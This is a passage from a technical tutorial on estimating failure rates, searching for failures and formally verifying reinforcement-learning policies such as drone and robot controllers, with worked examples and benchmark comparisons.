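The raw figure is fifty times too high as an estimate for ordinary use. The weighted figure is correct on average but can make the team overconfident. The extra windy tests reveal almost nothing about calm air, where the drone spends 99% of its time, and the 500 calm episodes cannot exclude a failure rate of about 0.6% there. A single calm failure would have raised the weighted estimate from 0.05% to 0.25%. If the team takes a 97.5% upper bound for each kind of weather, weights the two bounds by use and adds them, the 95%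 upper bound on the overall failure rate is about 0.8%. With the same windy results, the team would need about 13,500 calm episodes without a failure to support a claim of 0.1%.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give a bound for cases that don't split so neatly into two kinds. The binomial formula no longer applies, because weighted results are not simply 0 or 1. They draw a share α of the tests from a region where they expect failures and the rest from ordinary use, which keeps every weight below W = 1/(1 − α). With V the variance of the weighted results and a permitted error of β, the failure rate is, with probability at least 1 − β, no more than

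p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

In the wind example, drawing 49.5% of tests from heavy wind and the rest from ordinary use puts half of all tests in heavy wind on average. The cap W is then 1.98, the weight of a calm episode. With 1,000 tests and the same results, the formula gives a bound of about 1.8%, worse than the 0.8% from treating the two kinds of weather separately. The formula's last term makes the bound worse because it depends on the largest weight and shrinks only as the number of tests grows.

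The formula does better with many more episodes. Dietrich and colleagues ran a million simulated flights of a drone under a conventional controller, with a permitted error of one in a million. The true failure rate was about 1.37%, the weighted bound was 1.38%, and the ordinary binomial bound was 1.43%. The gain is small for the added complexity, partly because failures were not very rare and partly because the predicted failure region missed some of them.

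### Learning from weaker policies where the strong one fails

Importance sampling needs a good guess about where the failures are, and a policy that almost never fails provides few examples to base that guess on. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) introduced a way to address this problem that later work still builds on. It starts from the fact that random testing needs on the order of 1/ε episodes to find a failure that occurs with probability ε per episode. After 1/ε episodes, there is still about a 37% chance of having seen no failures.

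They solved this by learning from earlier, weaker versions of the policy, which failed often. They recorded the starting conditions in which these versions failed and trained a second network to predict failure from the starting conditions. They looked for failures of the final policy by testing it in conditions where the network predicted that failure was likely. To estimate the policy's failure rate, they sampled these conditions more often and corrected for the oversampling with importance weights. The second network required no extra data collection because the weaker versions had already produced its training data during their own training.

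They tried this on a simulated humanoid and in simulated driving. The method needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a failure in one task and 3,100 times fewer in the other. Estimating the failure rate took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 in one task and 15,000 instead of 510,000 in the other. The smaller savings in estimation make sense because a search can end at the first failure, while an estimate has to account for everywhere failures occur.

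The method depends on strong and weak policies failing in similar situations. If training removes the old weaknesses but introduces a new one, the predictor steers tests away from the new weakness. The estimator is still unbiased, but most runs will underestimate the failure rate and a rare run will greatly overestimate it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls this under-coverage and warns that the few failures found in the neglected region can carry very large weights. A low estimate with a small spread therefore doesn't prove that the method has worked. Mixing in ordinary episodes, as Dietrich and colleagues do, caps the weights and gives the tests some chance of finding an unexpected failure.

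Later methods try to find the failure regions without weaker policies. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for language models on test questions that they almost always answer correctly. It draws questions, shifts the sampling towards the kinds that produced errors, repeats, and then uses importance weights to estimate the true error rate. It relies on errors being concentrated in a few kinds of question. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) deals with engineered systems that fail in several unrelated ways. It learns several sampling distributions at once and adds a term that pushes them apart, so that they don't all settle on the same kind of failure.

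### A pass covers one trained network

Training is itself random. The seed, the number that starts the random number generator, affects the network's initial weights and the experience the policy collects. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that different seeds can give completely different learning curves with the same method and environment. Uesato and colleagues found that the failure rate did not fall steadily during training, so even later checkpoints of the same policy need new tests.

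Averages over seeds can hide how much individual policies differ. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained a standard algorithm with 50 seeds on a simulated gene-therapy task. Sixteen of the policies completed the required sequence at most 15% of the time, while the other 34 ranged widely above that. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* trained more than 100 policies per game from one script, and their average returns in Breakout ran from about 350 to 750. Situations that defeated one policy defeated only about 24% of 20 similarly strong policies in Breakout, but about 88% in Space Invaders. Whether a test result also holds for another policy trained from the same script evidently depends on the task.

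Seeds can also differ in ways that the simulator does not penalize. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robot policies for putting a peg in a hole. Some seeds learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again, which worked in simulation but was prone to fail on the real robot. The remedy was to train several seeds, add random errors to their actions in simulation, and keep the one that succeeded most often. The paper reports that the success rate with these errors correlated well with performance on hardware.

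Test noise can look like a difference between training seeds, especially in small samples. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) measured both on a low-cost robot arm, using policies trained from demonstrations. In repeated trials with the same network, 40 of 100 outcomes changed, close to the 44 expected if every trial were an independent draw. Four seeds of one policy, trained on the same 50 demonstrations, succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 trials, but the paper's tests for a difference between them gave only borderline results.

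Picking the best of several seeds also biases the result. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.6% has about a 5% chance of completing 500 episodes without a failure. Among ten such policies, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does so, and the team would pick that one. The team therefore needs to test the chosen policy on fresh episodes before applying the zero-failure bound. For ranking the candidates, *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential tests from two policies to several, and shifts the allowed error between comparisons so that less of it is wasted than with an equal split.

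To claim that its training process reliably produces safe policies, a team has to treat each seed as one trial. If all ten seeds tested pass, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of future seeds would fail the same test.

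## Searching for failures in simulation

Random episodes measure how often a policy fails, but they are a slow way to find out how it fails. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* trained a Mountain Car policy that failed from 56 of 100,000 random starts, or about one in 1,800. Search methods try to find failures in fewer episodes by using earlier results, the training log or people's knowledge of the task to choose the next test configuration.

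### One round of fuzzing

Fuzzing comes from software testing, where it means feeding a program many altered inputs to make it crash. When fuzzing a policy, the input is a test configuration, and the policy plays the episode without interference. MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps a pool of configurations called seeds (unrelated to the random seeds of training) and repeats five steps. The example here uses the delivery drone and invented numbers.

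1. *Choose a seed.* MDPFuzz prefers seeds whose return changes a lot when the configuration changes a little. Suppose three seeds have sensitivities of 2, 6 and 12 points of return per metre per second of wind. The last of them has a 12/20 = 60% chance of selection.
2. *Mutate it.* A small random change raises the wind from 6.0 to 6.4 metres per second.
3. *Run the episode.* The drone gets past the tree.
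4. *Score it.* The return has dropped from 80 to 71. MDPFuzz also checks how unfamiliar the sequence of states was, using a Gaussian mixture model, a smooth density fitted to the sequences seen so far. A low density means an unfamiliar sequence.
5. *Keep or discard it.* A failure goes on the list of results. A passing configuration joins the pool if it lowered the return or if Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, would call its state sequence uncovered, meaning that the density is below a set threshold. MDPFuzz discards the rest.

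The new configuration lowered the return, so it joins the pool. Its sensitivity is 9/0.4, or about 22, which gives it more than half of the selection probability in the next round. After a few rounds, the search converges on the wind speed at which the drone crashes. It may then find hundreds of crashes very close to that speed.

### Breeding whole episodes

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, altered episodes beyond their starts. Their method, STARLA, is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of candidate episodes and repeatedly combines and mutates the best ones. To combine two recorded episodes, it finds a situation in each that the policy treats alike, then joins the first part of one episode to the second part of the other at that point.

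"Alike" has an exact definition. The policies in these experiments estimate Q(s, a), the return they expect after taking action a in state s. Two states match if, for every action,

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up and d sets how coarse the grouping is. With d = 5, estimates of 41 and 44 match, but 44 and 46 do not. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, predicts from the groups of states in an episode whether the episode contains a failure. STARLA can therefore score a spliced episode without running it. It also favours low returns and episodes in which the policy was nearly undecided between two actions.

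A spliced episode might never happen, so STARLA replays the final candidates in the simulator. If the policy departs from the episode, STARLA shows it the episode's state instead of the simulator's and checks whether it takes the episode's action. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend the substitution as a stand-in for sensor noise, because 94% of the mismatched states in Cart Pole were within a cosine distance of 0.25. That standard is loose because it allows an angle of up to 41 degrees between the two state vectors and ignores their magnitudes, so some of the reported failures may depend on sensor errors that the real system would never have.

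With a budget of 5,441 episodes in Cart Pole, STARLA found 2,367 failures on average, and random testing found 1,789. With 2,948 episodes in a modified Mountain Car, STARLA found 466 and random testing found 390. After counting the 1,500 random episodes that STARLA needs to get started, it found 25% more failures than random testing in Cart Pole and 11% more in Mountain Car. But the Cart Pole policy failed in about a third of the random episodes. A policy that fails that often needs more training before it needs a method like STARLA, and the experiment doesn't show how STARLA performs when failures are rare.

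### Predicting failures before running them

A surrogate model replaces most simulator runs with quick predictions. Indago, by Biagiola and Tonella, uses the configurations and outcomes recorded during a policy's training to fit a small network that predicts the chance of failure. It then searches for configurations where that chance is high and runs only those in the simulator. It builds on the failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues, which learned from earlier, weaker versions of a policy.

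The training log also contains every observation and action, which Indago does not use. *DreamTest* uses these records to train a world model, a network that predicts how an episode will unfold. Starting from a configuration, the world model imagines the policy's actions and their results step by step. At each step t it predicts dₜ, the chance that the episode ends there, and yₜ, the chance that such an ending is a failure. The score of one imagined episode is

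s = Σ (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₜ₋₁) · dₜ · yₜ

The factors before yₜ give the chance that the episode lasts until step t and then ends. Suppose an imagined drive has a 20% chance of ending at the first step, almost certainly in a crash (y = 0.9). Otherwise, it ends at the second step, probably safely (y = 0.1). Its score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. DreamTest averages the scores of several imagined episodes.

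In a parking task, the trained policy failed in about 1.4% of the logged configurations when DreamTest's developers reran them. With 50 simulator runs, the best version of DreamTest found 14.5 new failures on average, compared with 11.2 for the best rival surrogate and 0.5 for random testing. In DonkeyCar, a simulator in which a policy steers by camera, DreamTest found 12.2 failures and the best rival surrogate found 6.8. On a simulated humanoid, DreamTest found 21.5 and the best rival found 17.6, but that difference was not statistically significant.

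The imagined episodes are not very accurate. For example, some imagined cars drive on past the point where the real one crashed. These errors are less serious because the score only has to put risky configurations near the top of the list, and running those configurations in the simulator then shows which of them really fail. The best version combines ten world models, each of which takes between 20 minutes and an hour to train.

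### Keeping different kinds of failure

Mazouni and colleagues argue that a tester learns little from many similar car crashes. They use quality-diversity search, which looks for the worst episode of each kind of behaviour. One common version, MAP-Elites, divides behaviour into a grid. For a walking robot, one axis might be the distance covered and the other the time spent on one leg. The search mutates a stored configuration, runs the new version, and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. It stores the new configuration in that cell if the cell is empty, or replaces the one already there if the new one has a lower return.

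Configurations compete only within a cell, so one in which the robot quickly falls forwards cannot replace one in which it slowly topples backwards. People have to choose the axes, though, and if the axes don't distinguish two kinds of fall, the search may keep only one of them.

### Starting where the task looks hardest

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* proposes Prior Random Testing, which doesn't use the policy's rewards or states. It places each new test in the largest gap left by earlier tests. If a configuration is a single number between 0 and 1, and the tester has already tried 0.2 and 0.6, the next test goes near 1, which is 0.4 from the nearest earlier test. The midpoint between 0.2 and 0.6 is only 0.2 from each. When a configuration has several numbers, the method fills the gaps one dimension at a time.

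This rule tends to try the edges first, where the hardest cases often are, such as a pole that starts far from balance. Where people expect the hardest cases in the middle, as in Mountain Car, a change of coordinates puts those cases at the edges.

The paper measured the average number of tests each method needed to find its first failure, over 20 attempts. Each policy failed in fewer than 0.5% of random tests.

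| Task | Numbers varied per configuration | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Prior Random Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 4 | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 2 | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 2 | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 47 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

MDPFuzz did poorly in Cart Pole because passing episodes all had the same return, so returns could not guide the search. In Lunar Lander, some safe starts earned low returns and drew the search away from the failures. In Mountain Car, the starts around the failures earned low returns, which guided the search straight to them. Prior Random Testing was slower in Mountain Car because people had expected the failures to be in the middle, but they were some distance from it.

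The figures for MDPFuzz leave out its preparation, in which the experimenters collected 2,000 random starting states that the policy passed. In Cart Pole, collecting that many would also produce four or five failures, so a real tester would find a first failure before the search began. MDPFuzz is better suited to finding more failures near a known one.

### Looking for the likeliest disaster

The methods so far mostly vary the start of an episode. Adaptive stress testing varies what happens during it, such as gusts, sensor errors or a pedestrian's steps. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A second learning program chooses the disturbances. It receives the logarithm of each disturbance's probability as a reward and a large penalty if the episode ends without a failure. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities,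 so the program looks for disturbances x₁, …, x_T that

maximise Σ log p(xₜ), subject to the policy failing.

Suppose gusts follow a normal distribution. A gust of k standard deviations then adds −k²/2 to the sum of log-probabilities, apart from a constant. Suppose also that the drone crashes after either one gust of four standard deviations, which gives a sum of −8, or five gusts of two, which give −10. The single gust is about seven times (e²) as likely, so the search should report that one. A fuzzer that only checks for crashes would treat the two the same.

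The result is reliable only if someone supplies a realistic model of how likely different winds are. The most likely failure path also may not represent the most common kind of failure. Over 20 time steps, one gust can be timed in 20 ways and five gusts in 15,504, so sequences of five moderate gusts could cause more crashes in total even though each particular sequence is less likely.

### Six methods with 12 hours each

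Kang and colleagues gave six methods the same policies and 12 hours of testing, and repeated each run five times. Three of the methods were random testing, an updated version of MDPFuzz, and a quality-diversity method they call QDFuzz. The fourth, CureFuzz, favours situations that a network predicts poorly. The fifth, G-Model, generates configurations with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The sixth, SeqDivFuzz, stops an episode early if its states resemble those of earlier episodes. All failures had to pass the check against a stronger validation policy.

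| Method | BipedalWalker: tests | Distinct failures | Failures per 100 tests | CARLA: tests | Distinct failures | Failures per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 | 1,909 | 291 | 15.2 |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 | 2,377 | 157 | 6.6 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 | 2,175 | 195 | 9.0 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.0 | 2,380 | 188 | 7.9 |
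| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 2,217 | 140 | 6.3 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 | 2,067 | 77 | 3.8 |

The number of failures a method finds in 12 hours depends on how many tests it runs as well as the share of them that fail. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz found 97 failures and random testing found 8,026, but SeqDivFuzz ran only a sixtieth as many tests because it spent most of its time comparing states. Its failures per test were not much lower. QDFuzz had the most failures per test of the six methods but still found fewer failures than random testing, because it ran fewer than a third as many tests.

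A method can also run out of seeds. In every repeat on BipedalWalker, CureFuzz started with 1,000 seeds and found 1,000 failures, which suggests that it dropped each seed after one failure. Kang and colleagues report that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds so aggressively that both finished on BipedalWalker within eight hours.

On CARLA, each test took about 20 seconds whichever method chose it, so speed mattered less. MDPFuzz found failures at more than twice the rate of random testing. Over five repeats, however, the standard deviation was 55% of the mean for MDPFuzz and 68% for QDFuzz, so their ranking could easily reverse in a rerun. In Mountain Car, the simplest task, MDPFuzz found only slightly more failures than random testing (5,861 versus 5,731).

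### Counting kinds of failure

Kang and colleagues count two failures as distinct if the starting configuration or the trajectory differs. Under that rule, a drone's crashes in winds of 6.90 and 6.91 metres per second count as two failures, though one weakness probably explains both. A method that keeps mutating known failures can quickly collect near-duplicates like these.

Clustering is the usual remedy. The tester describes each failure as a list of numbers, groups similar lists and counts the groups that a method reached. Kang and colleagues did this once for the configurations and once for the trajectories. They chose the number of groups with the silhouette coefficient, which for each failure is

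(b − a)/max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other failures in its group and b the average distance to those in the nearest other group. With a = 1 and b = 4, the coefficient is 0.75, which indicates a clear separation. A value near 0 means that the failure could belong to either group.

This changed the ranking. On CARLA, MDPFuzz's trajectories fell into only 2.0 groups on average, while random testing reached 6.2 and G-Model 10.4. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz reached 16.4 groups and random testing 15.8, a difference well within the variation between repeats. Varied tests don't always produce varied failures. SeqDivFuzz's failures on BipedalWalker came from 8 groups of configurations but followed only 2 groups of trajectories.

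The silhouette coefficient needs at least two groups, so a result of 2.0 may mean that all the failures were alike. The groups also may not correspond to separate faults. Kang and colleagues looked at two examples from each of two groups on BipedalWalker and found forward falls in one and backward falls in the other, which is encouraging but covers only four episodes. DreamTest's developers repeated their comparison for every number of groups from 2 to 40 to avoid relying on a single number.

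The starting configurations that made the policies fail barely overlapped between methods, which Kang and colleagues take as evidence that the methods expose different weaknesses. This is weak evidence if they compared exact configurations, because a configuration has 15 or 66 numbers and two runs of random testing would also share almost none. Another of their experiments is evidence against their interpretation. They trained a warning system on the last 25 steps before the failures that one method had found on BipedalWalker, then tested it on failures from the other methods. It was right at least 93% of the time for every pairing, so robots about to fall evidently look much alike, whichever method found the failure. The trajectory groups are better evidence that combining methods helps.

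### Old labels and old failures

Searches that learn from the training log can also mislead evaluators, because the log's entries come from earlier versions of the policy. In the DreamTest study, rerunning logged configurations with the final policy changed the outcome in 2.0% of cases for parking, 7.9% for the humanoid and 10.0% for DonkeyCar.

Few outcomes changed in the parking reruns, but the changes affected most of the recorded failures because failures were so rare. About 118 of the 4,547 rerun configurations had a recorded failure, and 71 of these passed when rerun. Another 20 configurations had passed before but failed when rerun. A surrogate could therefore score well by predicting failures that no longer occur. Some of the changes may come from randomness in the simulator rather than from learning, but either way, one old label is a poor guide to how the final policy behaves.

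A second problem with the log is that a search that uses its recorded failures as seeds can mostly repeat them. In DonkeyCar, a genetic search guided by DreamTest returned an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of them exactly repeated failures in the log, and only 3.8 were new. Scoring 3,000 fresh configurations and running the 50 riskiest produced 12.2 new failures. The researchers suggest that the world model recognised the dangerous area around a known failure so well that the genetic search never left it.

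Their evaluation counts a failure as new only if its configuration differs from that of every recorded failure after rounding to four decimal places. This removes exact copies but not near-duplicates, so the evaluation also needs clustering. The 3.8 new failures fell into an average of 1.1 groups, and the 12.2 fell into 4.8.

### Would the tests notice a bad policy?

When every candidate passes a set of tests, the candidates may be good or the tests may be too easy. Mutation testing distinguishes the two by checking whether the tests catch deliberate faults. The team makes several copies of the training program, introduces one defect into each, and uses them to train policies called mutants. (A fuzzer mutates the tests, not the training program.) The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect.

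Suppose a team compares 40 random configurations with 40 that it found by searching. It trains ten normal policies and ten for each defect, and counts a defect as detected if the average number of failures rises by at least three. These results are invented:

| Training program | Average failures in 40 random tests | Average failures in 40 searched tests |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 4 |
| Noise added to the reward | 1 | 9 |
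| Discount factor removed | 12 | 20 |
| End of episode not recorded | 2 | 11 |
| Exploration stopped too early | 6 | 15 |
| Slightly different learning rate | 1 | 4 |

The random tests detect two of the five defects (a score of 40%), and the searched tests detect four (80%). Both miss the changed learning rate, but it may not have made the policies any worse, in which case no fair test could detect it. Leaving it out raises the scores to 50% and 100%.

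Two normal policies can also differ, so the team needs a rule, such as the threshold of three, for deciding when a mutant differs enough to count as detected. Tambon and colleagues (2023), who built the mutation-testing tool RLMutation, compared several such rules and found that the choice can change whether a mutant is detected. Scores calculated under different rules are therefore not comparable.

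The defects should also resemble mistakes that developers make. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) built their tool, μPRL, from a catalogue of real faults collected from software repositories. In their experiments, mutation scores separated strong methods of generating tests from weak ones. This is evidence that the score reflects the quality of the tests, though only for the kinds of fault in the catalogue.

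Mutation testing takes a lot of computing, with 60 training runs needed for even the small example above. Kang and colleagues left CARLA out of their own retraining experiments because the training would have taken over a month, so many teams would be unable to use mutation testing there. A team can instead run the tests on early checkpoints it already knows to be worse, which takes less computing, but these may have cruder weaknesses than mutants do.

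### What coverage measures reveal

Measuring coverage requires no extra training. In ordinary software, coverage is the share of the code that the tests have run, and code that never ran may contain a bug. Code coverage is no use for a neural network, which runs the same code for every input. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017. It is the share of neurons whose output has risen above a threshold in at least one test. If 170 of 200 neurons have done so, coverage is 85%.

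A policy can reach high neuron coverage and still have many untested weaknesses. A single episode supplies hundreds of observations and may activate most of the neurons, but neuron coverage ignores the order in which they activate. A drone that turns too late may activate the same neurons as one that turns in time. In a 2020 study of image classifiers, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and made the images less natural. The result may not hold for policies, but it is a reason not to use neuron coverage to decide whether a policy passes testing.

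State coverage has not done much better. Kang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found only a limited correlation between state coverage and failures. In the parking task with 50 runs, MDPFuzz found 0.5 new failures with its check for unfamiliar state sequences and 0.7 without it. The check can also be very slow. On the humanoid, it took about 553 seconds per test, or nearly 13 days for 2,000 seeds, and the researchers switched it off. Reviews of the evidence do not fully agree. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* says a replication of MDPFuzz showed that the check was effective but slow, while Kang and colleagues write that simpler rules often beat it.

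The evidence better supports spreading tests evenly over the configurations, at least when there are few dimensions. Prior Random Testing spread its tests most evenly and usually found its first failure soonest. G-Model bunched its tests together, and in 19 of 20 attempts on Mountain Car it found no failure in 100,000 tests. But covering the configurations evenly soon becomes impossible as dimensions are added. Trying just two values for each of the humanoid's 47 numbers would take about 140 trillion tests.

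### Choosing a method

The time that one episode takes can matter more than the sophistication of the search. On BipedalWalker, random testing took about 0.10 seconds per test and QDFuzz 0.33, including the time spent choosing the test. If every episode took t seconds longer and the failure rates per test stayed the same, QDFuzz would find more failures per hour once

0.0556/(0.327 + t) > 0.0180/(0.097 + t),

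which happens when t exceeds about 0.014 seconds. It would overtake MDPFuzz at about 0.19 seconds. A slightly slower simulator would therefore have changed the ranking. A team can do the same calculation for its own simulator after a short trial of each method.

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A few numbers per configuration, very fast episodes | Random testing, an even grid or Prior Random Testing | Missing a small isolated failure region |
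| Dozens of numbers, thousands of episodes | MDPFuzz together with a quality-diversity search | Near-duplicates |
| About 50 episodes and a full training log | A surrogate such as DreamTest, run on fresh configurations | Out-of-date labels |
| Disturbances throughout the episode, with known probabilities | Adaptive stress testing | A wrong model of the disturbances |

If two numbers describe each configuration and each episode takes a tenth of a second, testing a 100 by 100 grid takes 17 minutes, and there is little reason to use a more complicated method. On a simulator like CARLA, 10,000 tests would take more than two days and would barely sample a 66-dimensional space.

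A search method's results on one task are a weak guide to its results on another. G-Model found the most varied failures on CARLA and almost nothing on Mountain Car. Gimitest, the open-source tool by Gross and colleagues, lets a team attach different search methods to the same simulator, which makes it easier to compare them directly. That comparison should include random testing, and the final plan still needs random episodes to measure the failure rate.

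## Proving properties with formal verification

A search that finds no failures may have missed some. Formal verification can rule them out, but only within a mathematical model. Depending on the method, a proof can show that each decision stays within limits, that whole episodes stay safe or reach a goal, or how likely a failure is.

### Bounding a single decision

Network verification checks whether a trained network's output meets a condition Q for every input that meets a condition P. A verification program searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets P but produces an output that violates Q. If the program can show that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property for all inputs that meet P.

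Here is an invented network small enough to check by hand. A drone is flying towards a tree, and the input x is its speed above or below target, from −1 to 1 metre per second. The network has two hidden neurons, and its output y is how hard the drone turns away from the tree:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = h₁ − h₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The property to prove is y ≥ 0, which means the drone never turns towards the tree.

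Interval bounds track the lowest and highest value that each quantity could have:

- x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2.
- x lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
- y therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

This does not prove the property, because the range includes negative numbers, but the property is true. When x is below 0, y equals x + 1, which is never negative because x is at least −1. When x is 0 or above, y equals (x + 1) − x = 1. The bound of −1 is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at x = −1, with the highest h₂, which occurs at x = 1, and no single input produces both.

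Splitting the region at x = 0 fixes this. In the left half, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ is 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. In the right half, h₁ lies between 1 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. Neither range includes a negative number, which completes the proof. Verifiers use the same method, called branch and bound, and keep splitting wherever the bounds are too loose.

A method called CROWN avoids some of the splitting by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, so the bounds reflect that both neurons depend on the same x. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ equals x + 1, and h₂ is never above the line (x + 1)/2. So y is at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is never negative.

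α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition for such tools, combines these linear bounds with branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks it ahead of twelve other tools. The ranking is a good guide to which tool to try first, but it doesn't show what share of problems the tools can solve, because the organisers scale scores on each set of problems to the best tool's result. The tools' developers also voted on which problems counted in the main track.

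Verifiers can be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for an incorrect one. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a counterexample that works. If every tool wrongly reported that a property held, the organisers might never notice. Ordinary tests are therefore worth running even on a property that a tool has "proved".

Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while the computer on a drone rounds its numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to meet the limits exactly, but a tool keeps its points if the output misses by no more than 0.0001. A team can allow for small errors by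 proving a slightly stronger property, such as y ≥ 0.01. The small network above would fail that check because y is exactly 0 at x = −1.

Even a sound proof of this kind covers only one decision at a time. For example, a drone that never turns towards the tree may still hit it because it turns away too weakly.

### Following the policy through an episode

To prove something about whole episodes, the verifier also needs a model of how the world responds. Let f give the next state:

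xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ))

Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible initial states and computes a set that contains every state that could come next. It then repeats this from the new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for the number of steps computed. The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the analysis uses larger, simpler ones, such as boxes.

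These extra margins can grow quickly. Suppose a drone starts up to 1 metre to either side of its planned path, and at each step the policy moves it halfway back. After ten steps it is within a millimetre of the path. But if the analysis bounds the position and the correction separately, it combines a position between −1 and 1 with a correction between −0.5 and 0.5, and calculates that the next position is between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the interval extends about 58 metres either way, so the analysis can't rule out a crash into most nearby objects.

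Early tools that enclosed the network's outputs in boxes had this problem, according to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026). Later tools use more flexible shapes, or approximate the network with a polynomial, to preserve the link between position and correction. But the survey finds that these methods have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars, and that they need a very accurate model without randomness.

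The calculation can also run backwards, from the unsafe states to all the states that could lead to them. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does this while assuming that wind or any other disturbance is always as harmful as possible. The classical version works on a grid, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Newer versions replace the grid with a neural network, which can handle more dimensions but only approximates the answer.

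A proof for 20 steps doesn't cover step 21 unless the analysis finds an invariant set, a region that the system can't leave once it has entered. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, found one for a simulated unicycle, a simple vehicle with a position and a heading. The box containing all possible states at step 23 fitted inside the box for step 22, so every later state must stay in the step 22 box too. The guarantee was loose, because the goal area was 1 unit wide, while the box was about 5.5 units long and began 3 units short of the goal.

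### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A certificate replaces the step-by-step calculation with a function whose value shows that the policy is safe or making progress. A barrier function h proves safety. For a fixed policy π, its conditions are:

1. h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state.
2. h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(f(x, π(x))) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x), for some fixed γ above 0 and at most 1.

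With γ = 0.9, h may lose up to 90% of its value in one step, but it can't become negative. An episode that starts with h at or above zero therefore never reaches an unsafe state, however long it lasts.

*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels, 2025) weakens the third condition, requiring only that at least one permitted action satisfy it. The method took about 12 minutes on a laptop to find a barrier function for Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task whose state has four numbers. The result proves that a safe action always exists from states inside the barrier, but not that a particular network will choose it. A separate program would have to make the system take a safe action while it runs.

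A Lyapunov function V proves that the system reaches its goal. V falls by at least a fixed amount ε at every step outside the goal, like a fuel gauge that can't go below empty. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combined the two ideas in one function with three conditions:

1. V(x) ≤ β for every starting state.
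2. V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state, where α is greater than β.
3. V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) ≥ ε for every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ β.

V starts no higher than β and keeps falling until the system reaches the goal, so V never reaches α and the system never enters an unsafe state. If ψ is the lowest value V can take, it can fall at most (β − ψ)/ε times, so the system must reach the goal within that many steps.

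Checking these conditions requires looking only one step ahead, though from every relevant state. This is the main advantage of certificates over methods that follow the whole episode. However, Manganaris and colleagues note that certificates usually prove only simple properties, such as staying in one region or settling in another. A team can also train a network as a certificate using only sampled episodes. This is a useful way to get a candidate, but it isn't a proof unless the team also checks the states between the samples.

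### Calculating the probability of failure

A policy that will occasionally fail in bad luck can't pass a proof that it never fails. Probabilistic model checking instead calculates how often it would fail in a finite model. The model lists the possible states and gives the probability of each move between them under the policy. Let p(s) be the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from s. Then p is 1 for unsafe states, 0 for states from which the system can't reach an unsafe one, and for the rest

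p(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) p(s′), summed over every next state s′.

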